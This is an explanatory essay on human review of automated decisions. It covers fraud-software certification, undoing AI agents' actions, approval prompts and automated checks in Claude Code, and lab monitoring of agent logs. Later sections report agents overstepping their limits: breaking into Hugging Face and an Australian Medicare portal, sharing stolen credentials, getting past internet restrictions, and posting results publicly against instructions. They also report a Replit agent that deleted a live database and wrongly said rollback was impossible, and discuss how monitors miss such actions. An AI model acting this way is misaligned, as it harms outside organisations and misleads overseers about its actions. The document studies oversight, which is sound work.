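Fixed limits are less useful against fraud, because a fraudulent payment can look like any other. A bank that lets software approve payments therefore needs evidence of how often the software is wrong. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, a preprint from August 2026, Jie Deng of Tongji University in Shanghai proposes a method for deciding when that evidence is good enough. Deng starts with software that gives each payment a fraud score between 0 and 1. The software approves payments that score below a lower threshold and blocks those that score above an upper one, and an analyst reviews the rest.

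The bank sets separate limits for two kinds of error. In most of Deng's tests, at most 2% of approved payments may be fraudulent, and at most 5% of blocked payments may be legitimate. The software may approve or block payments in a band only with enough evidence that the error rate there is within the limit. Otherwise those payments go to analysts.

The evidence comes from random audits, in which every payment has the same chance of selection, say 10%, whatever its score. An audit adds a review only if the software handled the payment, since an analyst would review the others anyway. Random selection avoids the selective-labels problem that the IRS has with its targeted audits.

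The bank can count an audit only once it knows the true outcome, so the evidence is always somewhat old. The bank can include more audits by looking further back, but that makes the average audit older. If outcomes take three days to arrive and the bank combines 25 days of audits, their average age is 15 days.

Fraudsters may have changed tactics since then. The bank must therefore declare in advance how much the error rate could have risen per day, and the method allows automation only if

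upper bound from the audits + daily allowance × average age ≤ limit

If the bank allows 0.01 percentage points a day for change and its audits are 15 days old on average, it adds 0.15 points to the bound. The rule of three gives roughly how many audits the bank needs if it finds no errors. For a 2% limit, that is about 150 audits with no allowance for change, or about 300 if the allowance is half the limit.

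### Why past audits need an assumption about change

Deng proves that a bank needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose the software approves a batch of payments today and the true outcomes will arrive in three weeks. Imagine two worlds in which everything the bank has seen so far is the same, including the payments, their scores and the results of earlier audits. All of today's approved payments are legitimate in one world and fraudulent in the other.

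Because the bank has the same information in both worlds, it makes the same decision in both. If it certifies that today's error rate is below 2%, it is right in the first world and wrong in the second. Better statistics can't help, because the two worlds differ only in outcomes that nobody has seen yet.

The second world is extreme, and the proof formalizes an old point about predicting the future from the past. Audits can still support a guarantee if the bank limits how fast the error rate can change, but the bank has to justify that limit with something other than the audits. Knight's case was close to the extreme. Its router had handled customers' orders without this fault in July, and auditing those orders would not have revealed what the eighth server would do on 1 August.

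### The record of 6,643 audits

Deng works through one day's decision using IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online purchases. By that day the simulated bank had 6,643 audits with known outcomes among payments that scored 0.0373 or less. Of these payments, 85 were fraudulent, an error rate of 1.28%. The upper bound on the true rate is the value of p that solves

n × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] = ln(1/δ)

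Here n is the number of audits, q is the observed error rate and δ is the permitted chance of a wrong certificate for this one test. If the audits find no errors, the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = δ, from which the rule of three is derived. In this case the bound is 1.906%, just below the 2% limit, so the software may approve these payments.

An ordinary 95% upper bound on the error rate, given 85 errors in 6,643 audits, would be about 1.5%. Deng's bound is higher because the method tests up to 40 thresholds for each kind of action and repeats the tests every day. With so many tests, some threshold would eventually pass by luck, so the method makes each test much stricter.

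The certificate includes no allowance for a rise in the error rate since the audits. The audits were 15.21 days old on average, and the bound was only 0.094 percentage points below the limit. An allowance of more than about 0.006 points a day would therefore have made this threshold fail, although a lower threshold might still have passed.

That day, 3,267 payments arrived. The software approved 2,777 and sent 490 to analysts. It blocked none, because the evidence didn't support automatic blocking. Analysts also audited 308 of the approved payments, so they reviewed 798 in all, or 24.4% of the day's payments. According to the dataset, 41 of the approved payments (1.48%) were fraudulent. That rate is within the limit, and chance could easily explain why it is higher than 1.28%.

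### How much auditing is enough?

The table gives Deng's average results when the bank allows for no change in the error rate. The middle two columns, calculated from Deng's figures, split the total human review into its parts.

| Dataset | Automated | Left to analysts | Audits of automated cases | Total human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (online purchases) | 84.4% | 15.6% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
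| ULB-Worldline (European card payments) | 67.4% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ (Bitcoin transactions) | 81.3% | 18.7% | 24.4% | 43.1% |

The rows aren't a ranking, because Deng audited 10%, 20% and 30% of cases respectively and set a much stricter limit of 0.1% for approvals in the European card data. On Elliptic++, auditing the software's decisions took more work than deciding the cases it couldn't handle.

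Deng also varied the audit rate on the online purchases, with outcomes arriving after three days. The second column below is calculated from the total.

| Audit rate | Automated | Total human review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 85% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 88% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 89% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, the bank has too little evidence to trust the software with some payments it could handle, so analysts must decide them. Raising the rate to 10% automates about another 8% of payments, which saves more manual decisions than it adds audits. Going from 20% to 30% automates only another 1%, while the extra audits cover 9% of all payments.

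Late outcomes make this worse, because the audits cost the same but take longer to become useful. On Elliptic++ with a 20% audit rate, the share of decisions that are automated falls from 75.3% when outcomes arrive immediately to 42.4% when they arrive seven periods later.

A simpler policy, which sets the thresholds from early audits and never updates them, also did well in these tests. On the European card data, it automated 88.6% of payments with 29.1% human review, and average fraud among approvals stayed well within the limit. It needed less human review than Deng's method on Elliptic++, but slightly more on the online purchases. Fixed thresholds would do badly after a sudden change in fraud, but apparently none of these datasets contained one large enough to show this.

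### How much depends on the stability assumption

The automated share falls quickly once the bank allows for change. For the online purchases, an allowance of 0.01 percentage points a day reduces it from 84.4% to 71.1%. The share falls to 53.0% at 0.02 points and 5.4% at 0.05 points, and at 0.1 points the software is not allowed to decide anything. On a fourth dataset, of synthetic bank account applications, over 99% stayed automated even at the largest allowance, although Deng had predicted that everything would return to human review.

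Deng tried to estimate a suitable allowance from earlier data and couldn't. For approvals, there were too few audits to rule out large changes, so the typical upper estimates of how much the error rate might rise between periods were 8 to 16 times the limit. The bank therefore has to choose the allowance by judgement. In one stress test where the true error rate was slightly above the limit, the method wrongly permitted automation in at most about 4% of runs with the correct allowance, but in up to 61% with half that allowance. An allowance 50% too high almost eliminated these mistakes but cut the share of safe cases that the method approved from 29.5% to 1.2%.

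The audits in all these tests are simulated. Each audit reveals the label already in the public dataset, so it never misses a fraud, whereas real analysts sometimes do. The European card data cover only two days. Deng, the preprint's only author, had already used the three main datasets to develop the method, so others need to test the results on a bank's own payments. The limits apply to the number of wrong decisions, not the money lost. In the European card data, fraud's share of the approved value was about three times its share of the approved payments.

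A bank could rely less on the stability assumption by borrowing from the rule for brokers. If it capped the total value that software could approve in an hour, a new kind of fraud could cost it no more than the cap before the software had to stop. The cap would hold even if every approved payment were fraudulent, so the bank could set it without knowing how fast fraud changes.

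## Software agents and actions that can be undone

An AI agent may take dozens of different actions in a single task, unlike a bank's fraud software, which makes the same kind of decision thousands of times a day. A language model chooses an action, and a program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. The agent might edit a file, change a database, send a message or spend money. Some of these actions are much easier to undo than others, so an organisation can decide for each action whether a person must review it first.

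### What undoing an action restores

An action is exactly reversible if the system can return to its earlier state. For example, programmers keep code in version control, software that stores every saved version of a file. If an agent damages a file, a programmer can restore the last saved version with one command.

An action is compensable if a second action can make up for it without erasing it. A refund returns a customer's money, but the customer may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime.

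An action is irreversible if nothing can restore what it changed. If an agent emails a salary list to the wrong person, it can ask the recipient to delete the list, but the recipient may already have read it.

Whether an action can be undone can depend on the system. Deleting an email, for example, is reversible if the program saved a copy first. Ordinary tools destroy more than their users may expect. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from routine engineering: deleting a database column discards its values, and regenerating a file can overwrite the source it came from.

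### How software creates a reversal window

A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment, say 9:00. If an agent damages the data at 9:05, staff can restore the copy, but they also lose every other change made after 9:00. The longer they wait, the more good work the restore would erase.

With soft deletion, the delete command only hides a record and marks it as deleted. A scheduled job erases it later, perhaps after 30 days, and until then staff can restore it by removing the mark.

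Delayed sending is a hold before execution. A message waits in an outbox for, say, ten minutes, and anyone who spots a mistake in that time can cancel it.

When a task spans several companies' systems, no single snapshot covers it. A program can instead pair each step with a compensating transaction, which is an action that offsets the step. If an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then finds that the conference is full, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight. Database researchers have called this method a saga since 1987.

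Later actions can shorten the time in which an agent's action can be fully undone. Suppose an agent wrongly raises a shop's stock count from 5 to 50. Changing it back a minute later, before anyone has ordered, fully repairs the error. But if 30 customers each order one item before the count is corrected, the shop has 25 orders it can't fill and must cancel or compensate for each one separately.

### Five hundred records and forty emails

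Suppose a company asks an agent to cancel lapsed subscriptions. The agent misreads a date column and, at 9:00, cancels the subscriptions of 500 customers who have paid. This triggers emails to the 40 of them who signed up for account notices. An employee discovers the mistake at noon.

By then, customers have placed 200 new orders in the same database. Restoring the 9:00 snapshot would repair the 500 records but erase the orders. If the company's log holds the old value of every field the agent changed, a program can instead reset each customer's status and leave the rest of the database alone. It should skip customers whose status has changed since the agent's edit, such as ten who read the email and subscribed again.

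| What the agent affected | What the rollback does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 490 records with no later change of status | Restores the old status | Any effects in other systems that used the wrong status |
| 10 customers who subscribed again | Leaves the records for an employee | Double payments to refund |
| 40 emails | Nothing | Customers who believe they have lost their subscription |
| Three hours without service | Nothing | A complaint or a credit for some of the 500 |

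The company can send 40 corrections, but a customer who has already signed up with a competitor may not return. Holding the emails in an outbox for ten minutes would not have helped, because nobody noticed the mistake for three hours. Requiring approval for any batch of more than ten emails would have given an employee a chance to stop them, and the record changes could still have gone ahead without review.

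### GoEX: check the result, then keep or undo it

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting agents act first and having people check the results, which they call "post-facto validation". They argue that it is often easy to judge the result of a piece of code even though it is hard to predict what the code will do. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but concede that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

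One proposal for software agents relies on undoing actions where possible and limiting the damage where it isn't. A user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address but refuse to give it access to a bank account.

The program GoEX offers two kinds of undo. With reversal, the action takes effect at once, and the language model writes a second command to undo it. That command may be wrong, so for files and databases GoEX first tries both commands on a small copy. With versioning, the system itself preserves the earlier state. It uses version control for files, and for databases it holds the change as an unfinished transaction until the user accepts or rejects it. This gives a firmer guarantee, but it can slow the database and make other users wait. It is also closer to prior review than the name "post-facto" suggests, because the change isn't final until the user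 accepts it.

For outside services such as Slack, a workplace messaging service, GoEX keeps a table that pairs each action with one that undoes it. If an action isn't in the table, the model proposes a way to undo it, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new action, but one mistake is too many if the action deletes a customer's only copy of something. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions listed.

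GoEX uses a cruder method to limit damage. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and gives the agent only that service's credentials. A request to send a Slack message would give the agent access to Slack but not to the user's bank, although a simple text match would presumably give access to both if the message mentioned the bank. The paper describes a design and does not report how often undo succeeds.

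### Tests of rollback

AgentRewind, a 2026 system, saves an agent's files and conversation at each step. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, and the system restores both and adds a note on what went wrong. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of 82 long engineering tasks when it could only continue from its current state, and 87.8% when it could rewind.

One task shows why rewinding helped. The agent had to repair astronomy software and then catalogue a set of images, including six deliberately damaged files that it had to leave unchanged. A wrong setting made the cataloguing program overwrite those six with valid images. Without rewind, the agent made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Starting over restored the originals but discarded the finished software repairs. Rewinding to just before the cataloguing restored the originals and kept the repairs.

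The agent needed both its files and its conversation restored. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound only the files, it completed 65.9% of the tasks, only slightly more than with no rewind. It completed 43.9% when they rewound only the conversation, probably because it was then wrong about what the files contained.

These results come from favourable conditions. An automatic test showed the agent which requirement it had failed, whereas in ordinary work an error may go unnoticed for weeks. AgentRewind restores only files in the project folder and can't undo network requests or changes in outside services.

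*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated versions of such services, including payments and customer databases. In a typical case, the agent renews a subscription for $1,200 and the payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees an error, tries again and charges the customer twice.

The researchers ran every task with and without a lost confirmation. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the runs in which the confirmation arrived, but recovered in only 46.7% of the matching runs in which it was lost. When two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, simply retried, they recovered in about 21% of cases. Gemini duplicated an action in 66% of runs and GLM in 51%.

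Recovery depends heavily on when the fault occurs. The table gives the commercial models' recovery rates on four multi-step tasks. The researchers added the method in the last column after their main comparison.

| When the fault struck | Retry without checking | Check what happened, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation arrived | 43% | 75% |

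The best remedy for lost confirmations was a change to the services that agents call. An agent can attach a key to each request, so that a service that has already received the key doesn't repeat the action. Keys raised the commercial models' recovery rate to only 33%, because half of the services could neither recognise them nor otherwise block duplicates. When the researchers made every service recognise the keys, recovery reached 97% with no duplicates. But because the program computes each key from the content of the request, a service will ignore the second of two identical payments in one task, even if the customer wants to make both.

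These figures come from 12 tasks with one fault at a time, so they are only a rough guide to real services. Sah and colleagues left snapshots and compensating transactions out of the comparison, partly because a company can't take a snapshot of another company's payment system. The survey *Always-On Agents* (June 2026) found no shared benchmark for comparing recovery designs, and UndoBench fills only part of that gap.

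Restoring an agent can cause harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security analysis of five agent frameworks in which restoring a saved state led to a double payment, unauthorised mail forwarding and a bypassed malware check. In the subscription example, if a developer restarts the agent from its 9:00 state, it has no record of the 40 emails and may send them again. The system therefore needs a log of outside effects that survives the restore. Planarian, a 2026 system, saves local data and records a compensating action for each remote change. This works only if such an action exists and succeeds.

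### Deleted data at Replit and Anthropic

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He reported that the agent had deleted the app's live database although he had told it to change nothing. According to the agent's messages, a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it restored the data. An agent's messages about what can be recovered are therefore poor evidence. If Lemkin had believed them and started to re-enter his data, a later rollback might have erased the new work.

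Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an incident, from the company's log of incidents with its own agents, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent found the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. A colleague who had downloaded a deleted branch could restore it, but work that existed only on the server would be harder to recover.

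In another incident, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Cancelling the token prevents further use but can't undo anything someone has already done with it. Anthropic doesn't say how much its staff recovered in either case.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a third incident, in which an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. An automated check blocked the commands before they did any damage. If the commands had run and the engineers had been saving the state of those jobs regularly, they would have lost only the work since the last save, but they could not have recovered the computing time spent on it.

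### Why approving every action fails

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of these prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they look more closely when a question concerns the whole task.

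Anthropic tested the attention of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

The first section's example assumed that reviewers recognise 80% of errors. If those who approve actions in advance recognise only 13.6%, while later reviewers still recognise 80%, the harm at which prior review pays rises from about $750 to about $5,750 per error. (Clicking a button costs far less than the $5 review in that example, but it also gets far less attention.)

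An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding the testers to the check would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic designed the study and sells the product. The testers had none of their own projects at risk, so an engineer looking after a live database might read more carefully. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour but points out that the automated check still lets 11% through.

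Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of turns (stretches of work between user messages) that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and stresses that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

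The figures fit both interpretations, since users interrupt for many reasons. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also have to be watching in order to interrupt. Most turns last under a minute, but the longest 0.1% last over 45 minutes, and few people will follow every command for that long.

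### Automated checks before execution

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for individual and team users of Claude Code. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project skip the check. A second AI model examines most other actions. It first gives a quick yes or no, and if the answer is no, it reasons through the case before deciding. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. After a block, the agent tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, the system returns to asking the user.

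The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

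The check's miss rate depends on the test. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in which the check missed 81% of risky actions, many of them because file edits skip it.

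Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, so the check doesn't necessarily explain the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

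### Review according to reversibility

People might read prompts more carefully if they saw fewer of them. In a sample of almost a million actions taken through Anthropic's public interface for developers, 0.8% appeared irreversible. If an agent asked for approval only before those, a user would see about one prompt for every 125 actions.

The 0.8% figure is a rough estimate because Claude classified the actions and judged each one separately, although a harmless-looking step can set off an irreversible one. Claude Code's exemption for edits to project files also overlooks what an action may set off later. Anthropic allows these edits because users can review them in version control, which works well for an ordinary source file. But if an agent edits a script that deletes old customer data and someone runs it, reverting the edit won't restore the data.

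*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader rule for financial firms. The system would send an action to a person if the action is irreversible, has a high impact or rests on a low-confidence conclusion. In the paper's example, a firm receives an email, apparently from a client, requesting a transfer of €184,000. The system recommends holding the payment and drafting a report to the regulator. Both steps are reversible, but the case still goes to a person. The paper describes a design and a plan for testing it, but has no results from real use.

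It would also help to show the reviewer, before an action happens, how it could be undone. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps in advance so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. In the subscription example, the reviewer would see that the 500 records could be restored but the 40 emails could not be recalled, and could approve the record changes while holding the emails.

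Soft deletion for 30 days offers little protection if a company audits only once a quarter, so the company should lengthen the recovery period, audit more often or require approval before deletion.

### Records for a later reviewer

A later reviewer needs to find out what the agent did and on whose authority. In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, each conclusion an agent reaches comes with the time, the agent's name, the event that started the work, the evidence, the agent's tool calls and a confidence score. The log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and it includes requests the system refused. To protect sensitive data, it stores references to documents instead of copies where possible. A reference is useless once someone deletes the document, so the organisation must keep the originals at least until the review ends.

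Undoing an action takes more information than explaining it. The log must record the old value as well as the new one and show which actions belong together. Patil and colleagues suggest that agents attach an identifier to their transactions, so that a service can find those transactions and perhaps roll them back. In the subscription example, a shared identifier would let an employee search the customer database and the mail system for everything the agent did that morning.

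A complete log may be too long for anyone to read. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models could pick out the decisions that a user would want to check. They took 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something, such as a clean-up that risked deleting saved data. The models saw only the log up to the objection. On a scale from 0 to 1, eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 for identifying the decision the user objected to. Arranging the log by what the user asked, what the agent did and what it replied improved seven of the eight scores, but the best score was still only 0.52.

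Software that passes its own tests still needs such a review. Sun and colleagues also made 500 small changes to programs so that each program did something different from what its documentation described, and the existing tests still passed in every case.

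## Review of agent logs at AI laboratories

AI laboratories run far more agent sessions than their staff could read, so they have a second model read the logs and pass the worrying ones to people. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it does this for the coding agents its employees use. The incidents of the following summer happened outside that monitoring, and people let some of the activity continue after other alarms had gone off.

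### How the monitor works

In March the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. The monitor receives everything the agent saw and did in a session, including its commands and its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). It refers the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. The agent has usually acted by then, so this is later review with a very short detection lag.

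OpenAI said its monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from local or custom set-ups that the monitor didn't yet reach. This share is small but not random, since people who build their own set-ups may also be doing unusual work.

The monitor found agents that were too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task, and some that tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it found no real case of sabotage or of scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate.

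### What the monitor misses

An automated monitor checks nearly every session and people read only the few it flags, so the human review is a targeted audit. To estimate how many problems the monitor missed, people must also review a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag.

Suppose agents run a million sessions, 1,000 of them contain a serious unauthorised action, and the monitor flags 800 of those. The 200 it misses make up about one in 5,000 of the roughly 999,000 unflagged sessions. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions has an 18% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of about 15,000, or 2,500 hours of work at ten minutes per session. Sampling more heavily from long sessions and from those with access to outside systems would probably take less time.

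OpenAI also ran a check that took less work, comparing the monitor's alerts with the problems that employees had reported on their own. The monitor had flagged all of those problems and others. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. With 20 reports (an invented number), the monitor could still be missing up to about 14% of such cases. Employees also tend to notice conspicuous failures, which a monitor probably finds easily too.

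A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its faults, or even hide its misbehaviour. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system accepted that this risk needs watching, but said that different monitors, including older models, check each session several times. He also argued that the usual misbehaviour is an obsession with completing the task, which gives the monitor little reason to conceal anything. The monitors' findings fit that description, but they would look the same if the monitors were hiding other misbehaviour.

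### Detection lags in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. OpenAI explained in an August technical report that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research work such as training and testing. The 99.9% was therefore a share of a category that didn't include the test.

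After the break-in, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and testing for similar cases. In mid-August it found that its models had also gone too far on the websites of four Australian government bodies. The most serious case involved a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The table compares these two incidents with an earlier one on OpenAI's own systems.

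| What the agents got into | When | When OpenAI found out | How it found out | When the affected organisation learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A server that supplies software to OpenAI's test environments | 26 June to 4 July | Partly on 27 June, fully on 5 July | A security alert, then an outage | The server was OpenAI's own |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | An alert about other activity, followed by a call to Hugging Face | It had detected the intrusion itself by 16 July |
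| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | A search of old records | 10 September, by email |

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events after finding the intrusion, but reported that the model behind it was unknown. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about agents on OpenAI's systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they might be looking at the same incident.

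The look-back that found the Australian cases covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. No human team could reread that many, but machine reading makes such a look-back practical. The cases it found varied widely in seriousness. In a statement quoted by IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI says the agents gained non-public access to the Medicare portal, whereas the data they downloaded from a health statistics institute appears to have been public already.

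Other companies have had similar incidents. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The earliest case had therefore gone undisclosed for about three months or more. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems.

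### Would earlier review have prevented the harm?

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's current monitoring would probably have given warning before the breach. The company says it would have paged its security team more than a day earlier, but this is OpenAI's own assessment of monitoring it designed after learning what to look for.

Even a slightly late alert could have limited the intrusion. The agents first obtained internal information from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and by 05:04 they had shared stolen credentials with other agents. They first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines at 16:07 and copied its source code early on 13 July. If a monitor had detected only the 04:38 event and taken 30 minutes to notify someone, and that person had taken another 30 minutes to stop the test, the credentials would already have been shared, but the agents would have been stopped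 more than ten hours before they ran the first command.

An alert helps only if the person who receives it stops the activity, and OpenAI had earlier chances to stop it. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents in the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of the software server. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

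Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the messages between agents. An error that someone sees and dismisses does as much harm as one nobody sees, so in the first section's terms, the low reviewer detection rate did more damage here than a lack of review.

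Outsiders have not fully examined those decisions. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their analysis to events from 7 to 13 July. The three earlier warnings fall outside that week.

Earlier review would have helped less with the Medicare portal. A model that OpenAI was training and testing had the task of researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. It got into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. A monitor with a 30-minute lag might have reached someone only after the model had the files. It could still have shortened what came next:

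- OpenAI took 54 days to record the incident.
- It then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later.
- The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister announced the breach on 24 September.

Better monitoring could have removed most of the 54 days but none of the 29. The delay mattered because anyone else who found the weakness could still exploit it. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that credentials were accessed, but its statement later that month listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. An organisation can't replace stolen credentials until it knows about the theft. According to both accounts, OpenAI found no evidence that patients' records were accessed. The government's systems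 had not detected the intrusion either, and Jose and Thomas report that the official investigation will examine why.

Some harm is done as soon as the agent acts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to share its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but it also posted them on a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Only review before posting could have kept the method private.

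### What OpenAI changed

After that episode and others like it, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a new monitor. Older controls checked each action separately, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. The new monitor checks the whole sequence while the session is running, rather than afterward. If it detects a possible breach of the model's limits, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

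OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gives no counts, and these were the cases that had prompted the repair. The more useful evidence is that OpenAI detected no serious circumvention in the first weeks after it restored access, although some may have gone unnoticed.

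OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it connected its agents with Hugging Face. The hacking test had run without the new safeguards, which OpenAI (2026) says it left off on purpose to measure what the models could do without restrictions. That is a reason to switch off safeguards that refuse or block, but not a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm, since it wouldn't have lowered the models' scores.

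The August report extends monitoring of the chain of thought to training and testing, with the goal of covering every model that has access to tools. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The test on 27 June continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, but under the new rule that uncertainty would have been enough to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers, which would make it less dependent on a tired employee's judgement at night.

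OpenAI offers customers a mode of its coding product, Codex, in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. In preliminary tests on records of the Hugging Face incident, this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session.

By 25 July OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the intrusion. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that in September the company held back a version of its Astra model that had failed its safety evaluations. That month it also paused training and tool use for its most capable models after another agent got past its internet restrictions despite the summer's changes. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.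 It also promised a task force with independent Australian members to work on faster notification.

### Auditing what the staff understand

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing the people who direct the agents. A person's approval of a piece of work adds little if nobody understands it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and the paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

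In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a finished piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling the staff responsible, then call those staff at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff must explain, without help from AI, how the work was designed, what it does, how it fails and what the results mean. At least one person has to understand each important part. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field knows.

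The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory may not release any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the staff show that they understand the work. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's right to release systems, and the unit must withdraw affected releases. Stopping early matters because once a flaw has entered a trained model, it may be impossible to detect, and the laboratory may have to retrain the model.

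The auditors would choose some work because it looks risky and some at random. While preparing, they may drop a case chosen for risk if the records already show that people understood the work. They must hold every audit drawn at random, because dropping the easy passes would make failures look more common than they are. The table gives the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure, calculated with the formula from the first section.

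| Share of work that would fail | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

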